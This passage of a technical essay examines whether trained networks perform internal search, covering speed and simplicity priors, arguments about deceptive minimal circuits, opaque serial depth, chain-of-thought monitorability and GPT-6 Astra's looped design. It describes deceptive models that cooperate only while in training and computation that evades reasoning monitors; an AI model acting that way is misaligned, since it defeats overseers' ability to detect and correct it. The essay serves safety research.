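bits. Picking one plan out of 1,024 is 10 bits of search. Suppose that P is 10,000 and that this search costs 5,000 bits to learn. With 100 instances, training alone provides 100 bits each, while the searching network gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 instances, the figures are 10 and 15, so search is better. The two are equal at 500 instances.

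This result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. If one rule worked for many instances, training would not have to divide its bits among so many policies. Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy model. They also think that heuristics have the advantage in many current systems, because developers use far more computation to train these systems than to run them.

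### What a bias can penalise

Whether less complicated policies are more likely to search depends on how complexity is measured. Training could penalise program length, running time, or length plus log time, as in Levin's Kt. It could also penalise the size or depth of a Boolean circuit that computes the policy. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

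Length plus log time is closely related to the speed prior, which Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed as a way of assigning probabilities to objects. *The New AI* states its basic postulate: all the objects that no method can compute within time t have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor the speed prior is

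S(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / time(p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x. They also define a variant with 2^(−ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−2ℓ(p)). In the variant, a program's weight falls by half for each unit of length plus log time, while Schmidhuber's original counts length twice.

For the robot's behaviour B, we can compare the 2,000-bit search with a stored table and with the imagined 5,000-bit set of rules that gives the same actions. The last two rows use the time taken to print the whole action table.

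| Quantity | Search | Rules | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,097,152 |
| Steps per decision | 32,768 | 128 | a few |
| Length + log₂ time | 2,035 | 5,027 | 2,097,173 |
| 2 × length + log₂ time | 4,035 | 10,027 | 4,194,325 |

The speed prior favours the slow search by a wide margin. In Schmidhuber's version, an extra bit of program is worthwhile only if it makes the program at least four times as fast. The search takes 2^35 steps and printing the answers alone takes 2^21, so no alternative can be more than 2^14 times as fast. That speedup justifies at most seven extra bits.

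Circuit size is much less favourable to search. A circuit has no loops, so a short program that repeats the same instructions thousands of times needs new gates for each repetition. A stored table also needs many gates, and the smallest circuit for B may well be the set of rules. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that penalising circuit size also implicitly penalises description length. Jacot's *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so about 21,500 bits are enough to describe any circuit of 1,000 gates. A short description doesn't guarantee a small circuit, however, because a short program can need an enormous one.

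Circuit depth hardly penalises B's search. A circuit could score all 1,024 plans in parallel in 32 steps, then find the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison. A table is also shallow, since its depth grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

### Why a fixed budget may favour rules

Vendrov (2022) answers the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* by arguing that training does not select for short programs. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time is expensive, whereas training adjusts the weights of a computation whose size the developers have already fixed. Vendrov's example is a computation limited to 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A search would use operations and memory that could have run a better set of rules, and its short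 description would bring little benefit because the network has weights to spare.

Suppose the robot has a budget of 2,048 steps per decision. That is enough to score 64 of B's 1,024 plans, or to run the 128-step rules 16 times. The network can easily store the rules, so training under this budget favours them.

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. In these tasks search takes little more computation than the alternatives, so a preference for short descriptions could lead training to favour search. This is close to Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that every instance needs its own policy. Both sides therefore expect search when instances have little in common, and they disagree mainly about how often that happens. Vendrov also makes an exception for evolution, which does select for short descriptions because the genome is much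 smaller than the brain it has to specify.

The argument is weaker when the budget is large. Standard training does not penalize operations within the budget, so the only drawback of a search is that those operations can't be used for something else. B's search would use only a tiny fraction of the operations in the chess network described earlier.

Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. In the comments, John Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan, even if it works mostly through subproblems and analogies. Vendrov reserves it for methods that evaluate many candidates, which excludes Gauss–Jordan elimination because it solves a system of linear equations by direct calculation. The definition of internal search used here is closer to Vendrov's. A network could be a capable general problem-solver in Wentworth's sense and still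 compare very few plans.

### The smallest circuit for a task

If long programs and long running times both count against a policy, perhaps the best policy cannot contain an unwanted optimizer. Christiano (2018) asks in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a system that performs well only because doing so serves some goal of its own. Christiano suspects it cannot, because if a daemon has to work out that it should perform well, a smaller circuit could perform well without that reasoning.

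This is hard to prove. The obvious method is to show how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same job, but a daemon's circuit could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure can find the smaller one, even if it exists. The intuition also covers only the reasoning about *whether* to predict well, so the smaller circuit might still use search to make its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer of any kind.

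In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit can indeed be deceptive, which here means that it can pursue the wrong objective in a harmful way. The argument has two premises:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with a given average performance first learns a policy internally and then runs it. An example of such a task is "classify this image according to this training data".
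2. On at least one task in the set, the policy it learns is deceptive.

The next step is to combine the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit reaches the required average on the combined task exactly when it does so on the original set, so the smallest such circuit is the same in both cases and is still deceptive on the same task. A commenter points out that this step uses no facts about deception or search and would work for any property. The step is sound, but the conclusion about deception depends entirely on the premises.

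The main objection to the first premise is that if minimising a circuit removes all unnecessary computation, it should also remove the learning and leave only the finished policy. Hubinger replies that with enough problems, a table of stored results becomes larger than a learning algorithm. For instance, it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The objector accepts that a table would become too large, but expects direct heuristics to beat both the table and the learning algorithm.

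Hubinger's reply seems right about stored policies when the training data are part of the input. A hundred images with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2^100 ways, and no practical circuit could store a policy for every one. But the circuit might still calculate the policy directly, just as a formula can fit a straight line to a set of points without comparing candidate lines. The first premise requires that, for some tasks, comparing candidates takes fewer gates than any formula. Such tasks probably exist, since most learning problems have no known formula, but proving it would require a lower bound on circuit size, which is notoriously hard to establish.

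The second premise is more speculative. Hubinger defends it by arguing that the fastest way to search for a program need not find the fastest program. A quick internal search would tend to find programs that are easy to reach, which are often short, and Hubinger expects short programs for complex tasks to include deceptive optimizers. But we do not need this premise to find out whether policies that use little computation can search. If the first premise is true, the smallest circuit for some tasks searches internally, and the conjecture about mesa-optimizers is false.

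### Speed and simplicity together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues the opposite. It compares an honest model, which stores the objective that training rewards, with a deceptive model that stores a simpler objective of its own. The deceptive model is shorter but slower, because in every episode it has to compute that it should cooperate for now and what cooperation requires. A third model stores both objectives and checks whether it is still in training. It is longer and slower than the honest model, so penalising either length or computation time favours the honest model over it.

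Whether the penalty favours the honest or the deceptive model depends on how many steps count as much as one bit. According to the essay, storing a fact should add less to the penalty than rediscovering it, because rediscovery means considering wrong candidates. Suppose that storing the rewarded objective takes 100 extra bits and rediscovering it takes 2^20 extra steps. If 1,000 steps count as much as one bit, rediscovery adds about 1,049 bits, so the penalty favours the honest model. But if the penalty is length plus log time, even doubling the total running time adds only one bit, so it favours the deceptive model. The essay's conclusion therefore requires a much heavier penalty on time than the speed prior imposes.

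The essay acknowledges that memory weakens the case further. A model that can carry information between episodes can work out the rewarded objective once and look it up afterwards. Hubinger raises the same problem in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, along with the possibility of an internal search for simple programs.

A strong penalty on time can also produce brittle heuristics. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict balls bouncing in a box, where each ball happens to collide only with its neighbours. The fastest model checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls mix, while a short general rule would check every pair. Hubinger still thinks more bias towards speed would probably make systems safer, though perhaps less capable.

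### Recent evidence on trained networks

Training can miss a short program even when the objective rewards short descriptions. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained transformers on parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. A solution they built by hand took about 870 bits by their measure and was right on every test string, including types not covered in training. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a network of about 2.8 million bits. It fitted all its training examples but was right on only 60.4 percent of the unfamiliar strings, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

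Parity may be an unusually hard case. According to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), several studies have found that transformers tend to learn functions whose output seldom changes when one input symbol changes. In parity, changing any bit changes the answer. The same survey cites evidence that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, when programs are written in RASP, a language based on a transformer's operations. This supports a bias towards short programs, but RASP programs cannot loop without limit, so a short one is also fairly quick, unlike B's search.

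Jacot's theory suggests that training favours small circuits instead. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, Jacot proves that keeping a certain weighted sum of the weights small leads to a circuit no larger than roughly the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates would be enough, the guarantee allows about a million. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when the running time is much greater than the description length, as it is for B. The theorem also does not show that ordinary training keeps the weighted sum small.

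The amount and variety of training data also affect what a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as minimising the length of the model plus the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.1 bits of correction per example, while an accurate rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no correction. The crude rule has the smaller total until there are 10,000 examples, after which the accurate rule does. On images of coloured digits, networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that the training data determine whether a simplified one-layer transformer learns a rule tied to fixed positions or a more general copying mechanism. Both results fit the idea that varied data favour general procedures, but none of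 the procedures in these studies needs a long computation.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) comes closer to testing search. Each model receives a graph in which several branches of equal length leave a central node, along with the node at the far end of one branch. It must output the first node on that branch in a single forward pass. Training rewards only the final answer, and each model is trained on a single branch length. Small transformers learned to plan up to three steps, and adding layers did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given examples in its prompt.

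Models seem to have more trouble finding the procedure than carrying it out. Language models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems did no better than chance, but some models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. When the models could write out their reasoning, they learned twenty-step problems in 20 training updates. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this kind of obstacle under the name *reachability*. Training makes small adjustments, so it may never find a good algorithm if unfinished versions of that algorithm do not improve performance.

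The successful small networks probably did not compare the branches either. Their attention patterns suggest that they started at the goal and followed the edges back to the centre. There is only one path back, so this works without trying alternatives. Vendrov's argument predicts this kind of shortcut.

Training can produce a real search if the data include written records of the search's steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves this for depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up. Above a minimum depth, each extra layer doubles how far ahead the network can check before a move. The proof relies on specially balanced training problems and a fixed first layer. For the related task of combining a long sequence of operations, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open when training favours algebraic shortcuts over working through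 the sequence.

Overall, the evidence favours Vendrov's view for networks trained only on final answers. They seem to learn procedures that require few of the network's own operations and are easy to reach by small adjustments, which need not be the shortest programs. However, the experiments used small or artificial tasks, and the results may not hold for a task as varied as chess.

### How much search a low cost rules out

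A policy that uses little computation can compare only a limited number of plans. If a decision takes W steps of computation and scoring a plan takes at least c steps, the policy can compare at most W/c plans. For the robot, c is 32. A measurement of 128 steps would rule out B's search through 1,024 plans, but the policy could still compare four plans, one for each direction. That is still an internal search by definition, and if it used the wrong objective, it could still lead the robot to the wrong door. The limit is less certain if the network can share work between plans, because c may then be much smaller than the number of steps needed to score one plan alone.

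A low measurement of computation is evidence against search in a particular network only if it measures the computation that the network itself uses to choose its actions. Finding a program that produces the same policy with little computation is not enough, because the network may be running a search that the policy does not need, as with tic-tac-toe.

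## How much serial computation an architecture allows

The number of plans a policy can compare is limited by its *total work*, which is the number of operations it performs, whether in sequence or in parallel. Its *serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Logical depth and Levin's Kt, as used so far, measure total work because they count the steps of a machine that performs one operation at a time. A neural network performs millions of operations at once, so its total work can be far larger than its serial depth.

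### Wide searches and long chains

Behaviour B's search takes 32,768 steps per decision, but its serial depth is only 32 + 10 = 42 if a wide enough network scores and compares the plans in parallel. The robot that hashes its pattern of doors 1,024 times does the same total work, but each hash depends on the output of the previous one. If repeated hashing has no shortcut, the serial depth is at least 1,024 and could be as high as 32,768. Serial depth therefore distinguishes two robots that logical depth and Kt could not, but it gives the searching robot the lower score.

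A wide network often needs extra operations to keep its depth low. Chess programs usually examine one line of play at a time and skip replies that earlier lines have made irrelevant. With 30 legal moves per position, there are 30^6 = 729 million ways to play the next six half-moves, but in the best case such a program evaluates only about 54,000 final positions. A network that evaluates every line at once cannot use one result to skip another, so it needs all 729 million evaluations. Each further half-move multiplies the required width by 30, though it adds only a few steps of depth.

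Route-finding involves a similar trade between serial depth and total work. In a maze with 1,024 junctions, extending every route by one step at a time takes up to 1,023 dependent rounds but only a few thousand operations. A network could instead record which pairs of junctions are one step apart, use this to find the pairs within two steps, then four, eight and so on, covering the whole maze in ten rounds. Each round tries every junction as the midpoint of every pair, which takes one serial step to check both halves and ten to combine the results. This reduces the serial depth to 110 but raises the total work to about 21 billion operations.

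Some planning problems probably have no such shortcut. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the example of planning when each action can lead to any of several states with known probabilities. An ordinary computer can solve this in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit can if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The conjectures concern what happens as problems grow, so they do not give the largest problem that a particular network can solve.

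### Long processes that flatten

A process that people describe step by step may not need many dependent steps. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state according to a rule. For example, an automaton for parity needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". On 1,024 symbols it updates its state 1,024 times, and each update depends on the one before.

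A network can avoid this chain. Each symbol determines a small table that lists the next state for every current state. The network can combine two neighbouring tables into one that covers both symbols, without knowing the starting state. It can therefore combine all the tables in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,024 symbols in ten rounds.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Parity is one example, since a network can add up the ones and check whether the total is even. In their experiments, ordinary training produced such shortcuts, but the trained networks were brittle on inputs unlike their training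 data.

The method becomes impractical when the automaton has a large memory, because each table needs an entry for every state. Twenty bits of memory give about a million states, and fifty bits give about 10^15. A search that keeps a long list of the positions it has already examined would have far too many states for this method, though it might have some other shortcut.

### Opaque serial depth

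A language model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a much longer chain of steps than one forward pass allows, because it runs the network once for each token. Within each pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. In a standard transformer, it can return to the lower layers only through the token that the model writes. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, where people can look for it.

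Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn this argument into a measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the serial depth a system can reach between two intermediate results that people can read. They treat the network as a circuit with two kinds of gate:

- a gate that combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger
- a gate that applies a function to one number, where the function consists of pieces that are each analytic (smooth enough to approximate by a power series)

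All numbers have the same fixed precision. Many circuits compute the same function f, so the depth of a network with S weights is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of the longest path in C,

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and have a size at most polynomial in S.

The size limit is necessary because of lookup tables. For the robot with twenty doors, a circuit can compare the doors with all 2^20 patterns at once and then combine the results. Its depth is about 26, less than the 42 of the parallel search. Any function of n yes-or-no inputs has a circuit like this, with depth not much more than n and on the order of 2^n gates. Without a size limit, a network that ran a very long calculation on a short input would count as shallow, because a lookup table could in principle store all its answers.

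The limit makes little difference for current transformers, because their inputs are so large that a table would be deeper than the network. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, reads up to 32,768 tokens, each represented by 1,152 numbers. A table for these nearly 38 million numbers would have a depth in the tens of millions, thousands of times the depth of the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include the limit for future designs that might do much more serial computation with a similar number of weights. They accept that other unreasonable circuits may fit within the limit, and suggest that experts may have to restrict the comparison to natural circuits.

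Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network's own arithmetic is nearly such a circuit, except that some of its operations combine more than two numbers. Adding n numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. The algorithm works backwards from each readable result, stopping when it reaches another readable result. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the greatest depth among the operation's inputs.

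### From a nine-step network to Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, replace negatives with zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers, replace negatives with zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
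| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total depth is 9, and the total work, ignoring the constants that neurons add, is 47 operations. Widening a network increases its work far more than its depth. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, the work would rise to about 2.1 million operations, but the depth would rise only to 25.

They did the same calculation by hand for the Gemma 3 models, treating the input and output tokens as readable. T is the number of tokens in the text.

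| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 to 20 steps.

They also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, whereas checking a new design by hand can take hours. The program's bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 percent higher than those derived by hand, because it misses some simplifications. For example, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in a sum the network already computes.

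The program gives a depth of 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token uses only some of the weights in a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token, and conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. They measured the mixture at 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, but this matters little because Gemma's formula still gives 8,626 at 512 tokens. A more serious problem is that the mixture has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which may explain much of the difference in depth.

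### How depth grows in other designs

The amount of serial computation allowed varies much more between architectures than between Gemma models. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and T the number of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive growth formulas that omit constant factors. The last column gives the results for a network with 50 layers, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072, assuming 1,000 reasoning steps for the latent reasoner.

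| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L (log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × reasoning steps × (log T + log D) | about 1.5 million |

In the transformer, an opaque path covers one forward pass. Each layer adds about log D steps to sum over the D values in a token's vector, and about log T steps to sum over the T tokens in the text.

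A *recurrent network* passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can take up to L steps up through the layers and T steps along the text. In *continuous latent reasoning*, the network feeds its last hidden state straight back to the first layer without turning it into a word, so the path can run through the whole network once for every reasoning step.

If a model can also store hidden states in a permanent memory and process them again later, these quantities do not limit its depth. A *text diffusion model* writes a whole passage at once and revises it over several rounds. If people can read the draft after each round, the model's depth is only that of one round.

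Some recurrent designs can be flattened into shallow parallel computations, as finite automata can. Mamba, a language-model architecture, normally passes a hidden state from one token to the next, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that an equivalent parallel calculation produces the next token with only logarithmic extra depth. DeltaNets, a related family of designs, can be flattened almost as well. Serial depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, so a model can run step by step in practice and still have a low serial depth.

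### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which intermediate results count as readable. If the written reasoning did not count, an ordinary language model would have the same depth as a latent reasoner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate result alone, and whether training pushed that result towards human language. They acknowledge that neither test gives a precise definition.

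In September 2026 Redwood Research published a more specific version, *NLS depth*, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. An intermediate result counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nearly all of its possible values come from that training, so developers have not added new symbols or continuous vectors.
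- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its hidden states.
- Training does not send gradients back through it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is compatible with these conditions even if it makes the model's reasoning illegible. "Readable" therefore refers to where the tokens came from and does not guarantee that anyone can follow them. Redwood Research chose this rule so that a company can calculate the depth before training a model. If the rule required legible reasoning, companies could apply it only after training, and it might encourage developers to train for reasoning that merely looks clear.

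The circuits also differ in that a gate may apply any function to two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 gates. This fixed limit avoids the term "polynomial", which is defined only for a family of networks of growing size. It still allows lookup tables for functions of up to roughly 80 yes-or-no inputs, so the robot's table easily fits. The limit matters for systems with much longer inputs.

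For a standard transformer, the NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072, this is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling D adds 240 steps and doubling T adds 60, but doubling the number of layers adds another 4,920. Redwood Research's detailed calculation for Gemma 3 1B gives 1,954, less than half the bound of 4,490 above. One of its gates can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative sum with zero, which takes three gates in a row under the earlier definition. Depths are therefore comparable only under the same definition.

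No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Redwood Research does not know the depths of closed models but would be surprised if any exceeded 34,000. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If this trend continued while training compute grew fivefold a year, depth would double only every three to four years.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one of the highest values, but it is misleading. Each of the model's 61 layers runs a repeated normalisation twice, adding 100 steps each time, or 12,200 in all. Each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any reasoning. Redwood Research calls the resulting high value a flaw in its own definition. Leaving these operations out shortens the longest path by only 25 percent, presumably because other calculations run alongside them and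 form a path almost as long. Kimi-K3, another open model with a high value, is less clear-cut because it uses a form of DeltaNet. Redwood Research considers its extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

Depth also does not reflect some changes in total computation. If many copies of a deep recurrent model switch from exchanging text to exchanging hidden states, the longest serial chain may grow only a little, but the amount of computation that nobody can read grows with the number of copies. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the largest amount of arithmetic that models perform together without a readable bottleneck between them.

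### Looped models and GPT-6 Astra

A *looped transformer* sends each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. Running the whole network k times multiplies its depth by k. A looped model is not necessarily unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. But loops are easier to add than layers because they need no extra weights. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, describes a research model called Huginn that trained mostly with up to 32 loops and could make use of 64 afterwards. The essay's AI-written literature summary mentions larger looped models that use only two or four.

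Latent reasoning increases depth much faster. Redwood Research's example is COCONUT, a method from Meta that feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer. A model the size of Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 such steps would have an NLS depth of about 2 million, more than 100 times that of any open model that reasons in text.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the method. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computation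 graphs of Astra and the company's other current frontier models are between half and twice as deep as GPT-4's.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so Pachocki's statement does not give an absolute figure. Pachocki also did not say whether the comparison covers one token or a whole answer. This matters because some looped designs save memory by letting an early loop at one token read what a later loop stored at a previous token. The opaque path can then grow with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops.

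OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs, a fall in chain-of-thought monitorability. Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without reasoning in writing. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. It estimates that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

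OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. That statement does not cover the fall in monitorability or the improvement without written reasoning, although OpenAI found that the improvement and the greater control were correlated. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Greater depth could explain Astra's results, but there is no direct evidence for it, and a model can also learn to do more in each forward pass without becoming deeper.

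Published depths would help settle such questions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report them for all their most capable general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, and let outsiders verify the figures. A company could keep its design secret by reporting the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, and the verifiers could rely on interviews with employees.

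### Ceilings on hidden computation

Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the serial computation a network could do between readable results. It depends on the architecture, so a network with random weights usually gets the same bound as a trained one. Two networks with the same architecture get the same bound even if one carries out B's search and the other stores B's table in its weights.

Trained networks may use little of the available depth for planning. Xu and colleagues' small transformers, for example, planned no further ahead when they had more layers. The transformers' three-step limit is not directly comparable with circuit depths in the thousands, because one step of a plan can take many dependent operations. But the result shows why a network's capacity for long serial computation is weak evidence that it does long hidden reasoning. Finding out how many layers a trained network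 relies on requires measuring that network.

A low ceiling on serial depth gives firmer conclusions. If each hash in the 1,024-hash chain takes at least twelve dependent steps and the chain has no shortcut, the robot needs a depth of at least 12,288, which exceeds the bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. No choice of weights would then let that model compute the chain in one forward pass, although it could compute the chain by writing down intermediate results.

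Researchers have not agreed on a depth below which hidden reasoning is harmless. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* discusses a threshold proposed by Fabien Roger, who counts a model as reasoning mainly in text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words. Roger estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so the threshold would allow about 250 passes in a row without words. Geoffrey Irving objects that a limit on circuit depth is useful only if it is very low, and reports that the circuit complexity experts Irving has consulted so far agree.

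Even a very low limit on serial depth may not rule out a wide search. B's search needs a depth of only 42 when all its plans run in parallel, which is less than one percent of the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

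## Measuring how much computation a trained network uses

An architecture limits a network's serial depth, but the trained network may use less computation than that limit allows. Researchers cannot directly measure the network's logical depth or K^t, so they rely on proxies. They skip or alter layers, test how predictable the network's internal states are, delete steps from its written reasoning, vary how many times it runs a repeated block, or ask it to answer without writing any reasoning.

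### Skipping layers

A transformer keeps a *hidden state* for each token, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. If a later layer adds the same thing whether or not an earlier layer has run, the two layers could run in parallel. The number of layers then overstates the number of steps that must run in sequence.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and then repeated the runs with one layer left out. If a later layer adds Δ to the hidden state in the normal run and Δ′ in the altered run, the effect of the missing layer is

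‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector Δ. A value of zero means that the later layer does not depend on the missing one.

Layers in the first half of the network strongly affected the layers above them. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another, although each still mattered for predicting the next token. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on later ones. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

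They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. If eₗ is the average effect of layer l on later computation, their *depth score* is

Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ.

A four-layer network with effects 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a score of 20/10 = 2. Reversing the order of the effects raises the score to 30/10 = 3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Each difficulty level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small rise.

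Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion using twelve models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger models used more layers, but roughly the same fraction of their total. Training a model to write long chains of reasoning did not increase that fraction, which suggests that such models improve by writing more rather than by computing more per token.

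The number of layers in use depends heavily on the definition. Hu and colleagues tried three:

- the layer at which the outputs stop cancelling parts of the hidden state and start reinforcing it
- the layer at which the gap between the intermediate and final predictions has fallen below half its maximum
- the layer at which the five likeliest tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five.

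For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on a sentence-completion task, these definitions give 43, 60 and 61 layers. By the second definition, one small model used 20 layers for sentence completion, one for school mathematics and 24 for competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. By the first definition, the four models trained to follow instructions used three to five more layers for school mathematics than for sentence completion. They used one to three fewer layers for competition mathematics than for school mathematics, so the pattern does not follow difficulty and may reflect the type of text instead.

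### Following one word through the layers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues suspected that averaging over many tokens had hidden real differences. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), they used short family stories in which the answer is a single token. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relationships.

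The *logit lens* applies a network's output stage to the hidden state after each layer, giving the word the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In several of the larger models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, and their accuracy was poor at every length.

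The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not how the network reached it. To study how, Curth and colleagues used *causal patching*. They ran a story containing the word "brother", ran it again with "uncle" in its place, and copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the first run into the second. If this restores the original answer, that hidden state carries the information that matters. If copying the changed word's state works at layer 10 but not at layer 15, for example, the word's information has already moved to other tokens by layer 15. In longer stories, information generally started to move between tokens at earlier layers, leaving more layers to combine it.

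The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models whose weights Curth and colleagues had retrained on the stories without trying to preserve their general language ability. These models used visibly more layers on harder stories, but they did worse on stories longer than those in their training data. Models with smaller adjustments, restricted to the attention weights, kept their accuracy on longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models that did worse had already used all their layers on the longest training stories.

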